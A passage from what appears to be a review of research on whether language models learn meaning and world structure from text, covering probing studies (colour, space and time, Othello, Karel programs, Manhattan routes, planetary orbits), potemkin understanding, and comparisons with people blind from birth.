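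Models don't always reason better with documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning. A smaller version of the model did worse with the documents in its prompt on some of the tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also considerably lowered scores when the documents were in the prompt, so unfamiliar words can make a model look worse at reasoning than it is.

### Inferring a city from scattered distances

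Fine-tuning did better in a very different kind of test. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues hid five well-known cities behind labels such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents, most of which gave the distance or compass direction between a hidden city and a known one. None of the documents named a hidden city or gave any other information about it.

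On a map, the hidden city's distance from one known city places it on a circle around that city. The distance from a second known city gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually decides between them. Treutlein and colleagues made the task harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and by adding errors of up to 200 kilometres. They also prevented the model from writing any reasoning before it answered.

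When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random. They also gave a 57% probability to the correct local dish when the four alternatives came from nearby countries. The documents never mentioned food, so the models must also have connected the label to what they had already learned about France.

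These scores depend on favourable conditions. A standing instruction told the models that each label encoded a real city, and the cities were chosen to be famous because the models strongly favoured famous names. When the hidden city was Ankara, they took it for Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. On known cities left out of training, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average, and they did worse for places within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden city. The experiment shows that a model can match a pattern of distances to a prominent city, which is easier than locating any point on a map. Probes would be needed to test whether the model holds a map internally.

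Treutlein and colleagues ran similar tests with mathematics. After training on individual inputs and outputs of an unnamed function such as x + 14, models could often write the function's definition. They could also work backwards from an output to its input, although they had only seen the input first in training. The researchers think the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the functions are simple and the model already knows how to invert them. The models were much worse at combining functions, and beat the baseline by only 6% when a question required applying one function after another.

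GPT-3.5 was no better at identifying the cities with up to 200 of the distance statements in its prompt than with none. This seems to contradict Lampinen and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A reversal or a syllogism needs one or two exact statements, which are easiest to use when they are in the prompt. Locating a city means combining many rough measurements, and fine-tuning could supply thousands of them. GPT-3.5 might also have done better with the prompt if it had been allowed to write out its calculations.

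The result probably also depends on how much the model already knows about the subject of the new facts. "City 50337" was a new label for a city the model already knew well, whereas Uriah Hawthorne was a new person about whom it had learned only one fact. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies the city result as induction, in which a model finds the common pattern behind many observations. It contrasts this with abduction, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain new data.

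The city experiment is among the stronger pieces of evidence that a model can learn something from text that no sentence in its data states. It doesn't settle whether the model's words refer to real things, because the model linked one label to another word, "Paris". The model, GPT-3.5, had also received training beyond next-token prediction.

### Training on 46 million triples

These experiments add at most a few thousand facts, but He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, further trained four text models on 46 million triples from Wikidata. Each model received a subject and a relation, such as a museum in Munich and "architect", and had to produce the object, here the architect's name. To save time, the researchers trained each model most often on the triples it still predicted badly.

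By the end of training, LLaMA-2-13b recalled objects with an F1 of 81.64% and T5-large with an F1 of 63.07%. Both handled common entities and relations better than rare ones. After some further training on questions in ordinary English, they could also use the triples to answer such questions, so the knowledge wasn't tied to the original format.

He and colleagues then tested two kinds of inference, using only conclusions that weren't among the triples:

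- Inverse: from (A, r, B), infer (B, r′, A), where r′ is the relation in the other direction. If Mara's mother is Edith, then Edith's child is Mara.
- Compositional: from (A, r₁, B) and (B, r₂, C), infer (A, r₃, C). If someone was born in Munich and Munich is in Germany, then that person was born in Germany.

As the models memorised more triples, they recalled the forward facts better but hardly improved on the inverse ones. This matches the reversal curse and is unsurprising, since the models were never trained to produce the subject. Compositional inference improved at first, but memorising more facts eventually brought little further benefit. On 350 general facts missing from Wikidata, training on the triples helped somewhat, yet the LLaMA-2 models did worse than the smaller T5 models.

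Some of the success on compositional questions may not come from reasoning. A model could guess from a German name alone that a person was born in Germany. A tester can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy when it recalls both premises with its accuracy when it can't recall one of them. If it does equally well in both cases, it must be getting the answer another way. Inverse questions can have more than one correct answer, since a mother may have several children, so the scoring has to accept any of them.

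### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Models can fail in a similar way with general concepts. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and when asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

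Their argument starts from how exams work. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, a function that classes each possible example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S that a person can answer correctly only if f = f*. A model has potemkin understanding when

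f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

An exam built for people would then pass a model that doesn't understand the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could use the concepts they could define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to classify examples, write new ones under added constraints and edit existing ones. The potemkin rate, the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly, was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The classification rate is doubled so that guessing gives a rate of 1, which means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

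Mancoridis and colleagues did not include a human comparison group. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong blogger wished for one but guessed that people would make fewer mistakes than the models. The researchers reply with examples of errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

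Some of the tasks also test skills besides understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Gemini-2.0 failed all its game theory writing tasks, but trouble with arithmetic could explain some of those failures. On psychological biases, Claude-3.5 made no errors when it wrote or edited examples, yet its classification rate was 0.62. Three psychologists set the correct labels for that classification task by majority vote on Reddit posts, and cases like these are often debatable.

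For a second, automatic measure, each model wrote questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. The rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, which Mancoridis and colleagues consider a lower bound because a model may also approve its own mistakes. For a third measure, models judged whether examples they had written were valid. Gemini-2.0 did worse than GPT-4o when grading its answers (0.86 to 0.46) but better when judging its examples (0.09 to 0.64), so it is doubtful that both measures reflect the same lack of understanding.

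Two later papers agree that the gap exists but explain it differently. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that correctly explain how to compare decimals but don't compare them reliably, and attributes this to separate internal pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the rhyme example may show real but poorly integrated understanding. In people, being able to explain a task is good evidence of being able to do it, but the two abilities may be much less connected in a model.

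Definitions may be a poor basis for reasoning in language models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models detect when a term is used in the wrong context but don't reliably assess definitions. They overlook missing parts of definitions and reject some correct ones after citing a problem that doesn't exist.

Learning from text alone doesn't explain these failures. The models that also trained on images had potemkin rates similar to those of the text-only models, and Qwen2-VL, which can process images, had the highest potemkin rate on classification. GPT-4o correctly identified the words as not rhyming, so its failure to rhyme wasn't due to never having heard them. The failures do matter for Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning is conceptual role, because defining a slant rhyme and recognising one are both part of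 the concept's role. A model that can do only the first has learned the role incompletely.

### Telling a missing fact from an unusable one

A model can get an inference question wrong for several reasons. To tell these apart, a tester can ask for each premise separately, ask the inference question with nothing else in the prompt, and then ask it again with the premises supplied.

| Recalls the premises | Answers without them in the prompt | Answers with them in the prompt | Most likely reading |
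|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The facts are missing, or the test used a wording or order that doesn't retrieve them |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model has the facts and can make the inference, but can't use the stored facts for it |
| Yes | No | No | The reasoning or the format of the question is the obstacle |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model combines the facts, or recalls a conclusion it has read |
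| No | Yes | Yes | The model is guessing from an association or has learned the conclusion directly |

Berglund and colleagues' model belongs in the second row. If they had asked only "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?", the model would have seemed to have learned nothing about him in training. Testers therefore need to ask about each premise in several wordings and in both orders before concluding that the model lacks it. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to right and wrong answers can also reveal an association too weak to produce a correct answer.

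Running the inference question both with and without written reasoning also helps. A model that first writes "Mara's mother is Edith" has moved the fact from its weights into its context, where it is easier to combine with others. If accuracy rises sharply with written reasoning, the model had the facts but couldn't combine them without writing them out. Written reasoning may not help when the question reverses a fact from training, because the model still has to recall the fact in the reverse direction before it can write it down.

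These comparisons can show that a model cannot use a stored fact, but not why. As *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* points out, the circuitry for applying a principle may be absent, inactive or misapplied, or something else may override its result. All four failures can produce the same wrong answer, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model.

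## Looking for the structure of the world inside the model

Most of the tests so far judge a model by its answers. Researchers can also record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text, and check whether they are arranged like the things the text describes. This evidence matters most on Piantadosi and Hill's view, because they think meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another.

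### Three methods

A linear probe predicts a property from a model's activations by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. To look for latitude and longitude, an experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run thousands of place names through the language model and record the activations at the last token of each name.
2. Use some of the places to find weights that turn the activations into coordinates.
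3. Test the weights on the remaining places.

A common way to choose the weights is to minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A holds the activations, Y the true coordinates and W the probe's weights. Fitting the probe leaves the language model unchanged. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

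Representational similarity analysis compares two sets of distances without training anything. Suppose we know how different three colours look to people and how far apart two models place the words for them. These numbers are made up:

| Pair | Difference to the eye | Distance in model A | Distance in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Red and blue | 90 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
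| Orange and blue | 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The units differ, so we compare only the order of the distances. A common measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

Three distances allow three comparisons. Model A matches the eye on all of them, so its τ is 1. Model B wrongly puts red and blue further apart than orange and blue, so its τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Three colours are too few for a real test, because a model with random distances would get a perfect score one time in six. Eighteen colours give 153 distances.

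Rotating the whole colour space, as Patel and Pavlick did, preserves every distance between colours, so a high τ can't show which colour a word refers to.

Both methods show only a correlation between the activations and the world. An intervention tests whether the model uses the information the experimenter has found. The experimenter changes the activations so that they encode a different state of the world, lets the model finish its computation, and checks whether the output is right for the new state.

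### Colours

Abdou and colleagues chose colour partly because researchers have already measured how different colours look from one another to people. They used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They averaged the samples that people called "red" to find the position of "red" in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then compared the distances among 18 common colour words in CIELAB with the distances among representations of the same words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all trained only on text.

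When the colour words appeared in sentences sampled from the web, the correlation (τ) was 0.26 for the best layer of BERT and 0.25 for the best layer of ELECTRA. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation, so it was unlikely to be due to chance. But the match was loose and came mostly from broad groupings, such as violet being near purple and pink but far from olive and black. The order within each group often didn't match.

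They also trained a linear probe to predict a colour's CIELAB position from a model's activations for the words people used for that colour. A probe with enough weights can memorise the positions, so they trained it again after randomly swapping them among the colours. A probe that relied on memorising would do about as well on the swapped positions. For the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, the share of variance explained was 0.74 to 0.78 higher with the true positions, so the probe must have been using structure in the activations.

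Much simpler word statistics also capture most of that structure. FastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, had a τ of 0.23 and a probe score of 0.72. Counts of the words within three positions of each colour word gave 0.17 and 0.71. The large models improved on these scores only modestly, although bigger versions of BERT matched colour space better than smaller ones.

A model might also learn the structure from text that states it outright. Abdou and colleagues tested one version of this, that a model learns about colours from sentences such as "the banana is yellow". Colour words that appeared more often in such sentences were no better aligned with CIELAB. Words that more often described a noun directly were better aligned, while words common in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" were less well aligned. The structure therefore seems to come from how people generally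 use colour words. However, the test didn't cover web tables of colour codes, and all of this evidence is correlational.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to look for a literal map of the world inside them. They used six datasets, each with roughly 20,000 to 40,000 names or headlines. The table shows R² on items held out from training.

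| Property | 7-billion-weight model | 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of a newspaper headline | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More flexible probes did hardly any better. Asking for a place's coordinates in the prompt also made little difference, so the model computes them when it reads the name, whether or not it is asked.

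These scores could overstate how much of a map the model has. Suppose its activations record only which country a place is in. A probe trained on labelled places could learn each country's latitude and assign it to every place there. It could then score well even though the model's activations don't record where any country is.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. A place's error was the share of places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so random predictions would score 0.5. For the largest model, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space, because information about which larger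 region a place belongs to could produce a similar result. When they left out a New York borough, the error was 0.43, only slightly better than random.

The map may also come largely from descriptions of places in the training text. Articles often give coordinates, and even word statistics encode geography, as Gatti and colleagues found for European capitals. Gurnee and Tegmark cite an earlier study that found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. The structure in the model is still real, but a probe can't show whether the model inferred a location or read it. Treutlein and colleagues' hidden cities are better evidence of inference, because no document in the fine-tuning data gave their locations.

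Most of Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence is correlational, but they also made a few small interventions. They found single neurons whose activity tracked location or date. Holding one of the date neurons at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Switching off a location neuron made the model worse at completing phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in" with "Europe". These neurons affect predictions, but perhaps not only by representing dates and places. When Gurnee and Tegmark switched off the same date neuron, only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were parts of years. Most of the others were parts of titles, such as album names.

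A straight line may also be too simple a description of how the model stores dates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses Gurnee and Tegmark's data to fit curves and surfaces instead, and finds them for both time and space in the smallest Llama-2 model. These describe the geometry better, but they are still only evidence of a correlation between the model's internal activations and real dates and places.

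### Board positions in Othello

The best interventions use a much smaller world, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, so the lists could not explicitly describe the board, which squares are neighbours or how discs change colour.

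The network's first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network only on games that didn't begin with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, but the network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe got at least 20% of squares wrong, but a more flexible one got only 1.7% wrong. A flexible probe might have learned to work out the board from the moves itself. But the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

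In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the linear probe had failed. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the experimenter looked for the wrong property.

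To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe read a different colour on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

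This is strong causal evidence that a network trained only to predict tokens can recover a hidden state and use it. But the network may not use the board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty, although editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions near the end of games.

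Other networks give similar results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves completely determines the board and every game obeys the same rules. Ordinary writing leaves out most of a situation and contains mistakes.

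### The states of a running program

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran an experiment close to Bender and Koller's Java example. They trained a network on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Each program was preceded by five pairs of grids, each pair showing the world before and after the program ran. The training text never showed the steps in between. Given new pairs of grids, the network wrote a working program 92.4% of the time.

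Bender and Koller had accepted that a learner might get meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if a developer had given it the ability to interpret the tests. This network had only learned to predict the next token.

Jin and Rinard trained probes to read from the model's activations where the robot would be after each instruction, which way it would face, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. But a flexible enough probe could learn to carry out the instructions itself, so it could succeed even if the activations contained only the starting grid and a list of instructions.

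As a control, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. One version swaps "turn left" and "turn right", and another gives all five instructions new meanings. They worked out where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained new probes on the old activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the probes should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones. The scores combine accuracy on the three properties.

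| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with changed meanings, so the network seems to represent something about what the programs do. But the most flexible probe still scored 76.1 on meanings the network had never encountered, so its score of 82.3 on the original meanings would have been very misleading without the control. The difference of 6.2 points may understate the network's contribution, because a probe could read the robot's true position and convert it to the new one.

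Jin and Rinard call this method an intervention, but it changes the labels the probe learns and doesn't change the network. The evidence is therefore still correlational. During the second half of training, the probe scores rose along with the network's ability to write correct programs. We'd expect this if the network used the information, but it doesn't prove that the network did.

### Valid routes through an impossible city

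A network that almost always makes legal moves may still have a poor model of its world. Consider a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without keeping track of the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use routes through Manhattan to argue for stricter tests. They turned journeys between points into lists of directions, such as "north, east, east", and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks generated were valid, and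 97% of those from the first network were the shortest possible.

The stricter tests compare the continuations a network allows after two different routes. If both routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after each. The compression score measures how often it does. If the routes lead to different situations, some continuations should be valid after only one of them. Distinction recall is the share of these differences that the network captures, and distinction precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

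| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A probe could nearly always identify the current intersection, yet the networks often treated the same intersection differently depending on how they had reached it. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a street map from the routes that the random-walk network generated. To fit those routes, the map needed streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate as the network's errors, the map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone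 could not explain the network's map.

This matters when something unexpected happens. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each network's turns with other legal ones, the share of journeys the shortest-route network completed validly fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk network still completed nearly all of its journeys, and it completed 74% when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

The training data for the shortest-route networks never showed a driver leaving the best route, so it did little to teach them which inefficient turns are legal. That explains some of their low distinction scores and their trouble with detours, but not why the random-walk network handled the same intersection consistently only half the time after training on 91 million varied routes.

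Networks sometimes succeed on these tests. Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and it handled forced moves almost perfectly. A version trained on championship games did badly, even though the two had looked similar on the older tests. Varied training data seems to matter a great deal in both Othello and driving, probably because expert players and efficient drivers encounter only a small part of the possible positions and routes.

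Vafa and colleagues also gave eight large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer, but its compression score was 0.21, so it often allowed different continuations after sets of clues that meant the same thing. The highest score among the eight was 0.53. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones may be more consistent.

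### Predicting orbits without gravity

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network uses its model of the world when it learns something new. They trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on small sets of other quantities that depend on the planets' masses, positions and velocities, to see how it generalised. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have treated similar physical states alike, but it often didn't.

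Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which has no physical meaning. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

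The comparison may not be entirely fair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but its orbit hardly does, so a network that is given only positions seems to have no good way to infer the force's strength. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas left out distance.

Othello networks did badly on a similar test. Pretraining on Othello didn't make a transformer any more likely to give the same answer for two move lists that led to the same board. The networks tended to group together different boards that had the same legal moves. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because their edits show that their network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, the task it was trained on, and a network can use a representation for one task without using it to learn another.

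In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the orbit network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens began with random vectors, so the network first had to learn which intervals were next to each other. A probe of the trained network recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and without accurate positions the network could hardly have calculated distances or forces.

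Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise during training to make them more stable. What the networks then learned depended on how much of the orbit they could see:

| Positions visible to the network | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it, much as Kepler did. With only two positions, calculating the force is the better method. The long-context networks made more accurate predictions, so doing well at this task did not require finding Newton's law.

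The reply shows that the original failure is not a general limit on learning from sequences. It also casts doubt on the claim that a network that encodes ellipses "has no world model", since planets follow ellipses. But Liu and colleagues probed the activations without editing them, so their evidence is correlational. They also simplified the original data and did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of learning new tasks. They agree that a network that only fits curves would probably fail in situations very different from its training data.

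### Whether text and image models converge

The Platonic representation hypothesis is much broader. As Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models grow and train on more varied data and tasks, whether they learn from text or images. On this view, text and images are both projections of the same world, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and a powerful enough model could recover the world's structure from either.

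Researchers test this with pairs of images and captions. They give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find the k nearest neighbours of each item within each model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

m = (1/n) Σ |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k

Here n is the number of pairs, Nᵢ(image) is the set of pairs whose images are closest to image i, and Nᵢ(text) is the set whose captions are closest to caption i. Han and colleagues set k, the size of each set, to 20. If a photograph of a harbour and its caption share 3 of their 20 neighbours, that pair scores 0.15. Two unrelated models would average about 0.02 on 1,001 pairs, and identical arrangements would score 1.

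Huh and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis in 2024, reported scores of up to about 0.16 between language and vision models, with higher scores for better language models. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain. A score of 0.16 is well above chance, but it means most of an item's neighbours in one model are not its neighbours in the other.

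Models trained only on text can, for example, write code that draws a scene, and Han and colleagues see such visual abilities as further support for convergence. These abilities show that text carries a good deal of information about how things look. They are weaker evidence of convergence, because two systems can solve the same problem with different representations.

The orbit experiments give some reason to doubt the convergence hypothesis. Liu and colleagues' networks learned from the same kind of orbits, but the most useful description depended on how many positions a network could see, so some represented the orbits as ellipses and others as forces. This shows that predicting well isn't enough to make networks converge. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns large models trained on many tasks. A model that had to do everything physicists do might well need both descriptions.

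The neighbour score can't show where the agreement comes from either. People who could see the images wrote many of the captions and chose what to mention. A language model may group harbours together because people describe them in similar words, while a vision model groups them because they look alike. Their neighbours would then overlap even if the two models represented harbours very differently in other respects. The score is also correlational, so a high value wouldn't show that either model uses the structure they share.

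## Comparing models with people, sighted and blind

Researchers can test what language can teach by comparing language models with people, as well as with vision models. People blind from birth learn about colour mostly from language, so if they understand it much as sighted people do, that understanding doesn't require sight. Researchers can also ask models and people the same questions and check whether the models do worse when the answers depend on the senses.

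### What people blind from birth know about appearance

Experiments mostly contradict the philosopher John Locke's claim that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Locke thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be the name of a texture. *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) compared 25 people blind from birth with 22 sighted people on verbs for seeing and for giving off light. Both groups understood that staring lasts longer than peeking, and that a flash is more intense than a glow.

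In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) investigated how blind people learn what animals look like. If they do so by remembering what sighted people tell them, for example that elephants are grey, they should know most about the features that are easiest to put into words. Twenty blind and 20 sighted adults sorted the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The last column of the table shows how briefly and consistently the sighted adults described their piles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

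| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The groups disagreed most about colour, which was by far the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. The blind participants' mistakes support this conclusion. For example, half of the group said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Colour is harder to infer this way because different kinds of animal can share a colour, as polar bears, swans and sheep do.

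Judy Kim's team later tested this kind of inference with invented objects, in experiments described in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021). Participants imagined finding an unknown civilisation on a remote island, where people used green gems for power, and judged how likely the next gem was to be green. Blind and sighted people gave similar answers, and both expected natural objects to vary less in colour than artefacts whose colour has no function. Nobody could have remembered the answers, because the objects didn't exist. But only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones.

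A blind person can therefore understand how colour works without knowing the colour of a particular thing. In the blog post *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott notes that some blind participants in these experiments thought polar bears were black and explained that this helps them absorb heat, which is a sensible explanation even though the fur is white.

Smaller differences appear when people relate colours to other sensations. In *How the Blind Hear Colour*, Saysani (2019) asked people to match colour names to musical tones. Blind people chose much the same tones as sighted people, except that they didn't distinguish red from green. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age, like sighted people, think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly.

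People can also give similar answers about colour while representing it differently in the brain. *How do blind people who’ve never seen colour, think about colour?* (Young, 2019) reports that sighted people represent "red" and "justice" in different brain regions, while blind people represent both in the region for abstract concepts.

### Why blind people are not a text-only case

Blind people lack only one of the senses that a text-only model lacks. A blind person can hold, smell and eat a strawberry, and needs language only to learn its colour. Few people have touched an elephant, but anyone who has stroked a dog knows what fur and four legs are like. Blind people also move around, handle tools and talk with others about objects in front of them. Trott warns against treating blind people as comparable to language models, and says the evidence is about whether understanding visual words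 requires visual experience.

Models are trained on far more text than people read. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, estimate that GPT-3's training data is equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading. A model can therefore learn many facts that a blind person may never hear, such as the usual colour of an axolotl, and may rely less on inference.

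In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 to guess how many colours an object has. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, many colours would help one object serve its purpose, for example by attracting children. All three groups guessed more colours for those objects.

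The researchers used the average guesses of 40 sighted people as a reference. The correlation between this reference and one person's guesses averaged 0.72 for another 19 sighted people and 0.59 for 19 blind people. The correlation between GPT-4's guesses and one person's averaged 0.50, whether the person was blind or sighted. This comparison favours people somewhat, because only their guesses were compared with the 40-person average, which smooths out individual quirks.

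Hauptman and colleagues also compared how far the guesses differed within each pair. GPT-4's differences had a correlation of 0.60 with those of blind people but only 0.23 with those of sighted people, while the two human groups had a correlation of 0.51 with each other. The researchers think GPT-4 and blind people learn about colour from language in partly different ways. Some of the difference between these correlations could be due to chance, because there were only 30 pairs.

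Their explanations differed too. A blind participant reasoned that a manual should have one colour so that it is easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 wrote of manuals that "most I've seen usually have a base color", as a sighted person might. This explanation is weak evidence of how GPT-4 reached its answer.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 is a text-only model. Hauptman and colleagues call the version they tested text-only, while Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models trained on images. A version that accepts only text prompts may still have been trained on images.

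### Rating 4,442 words

Colour is only a small part of what people learn through their senses. Xu and colleagues tested about 4,442 English words using two collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. Xu and colleagues used seven of these qualities, which they call non-sensorimotor because the questions don't ask about a particular sense or action. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. For example, they might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

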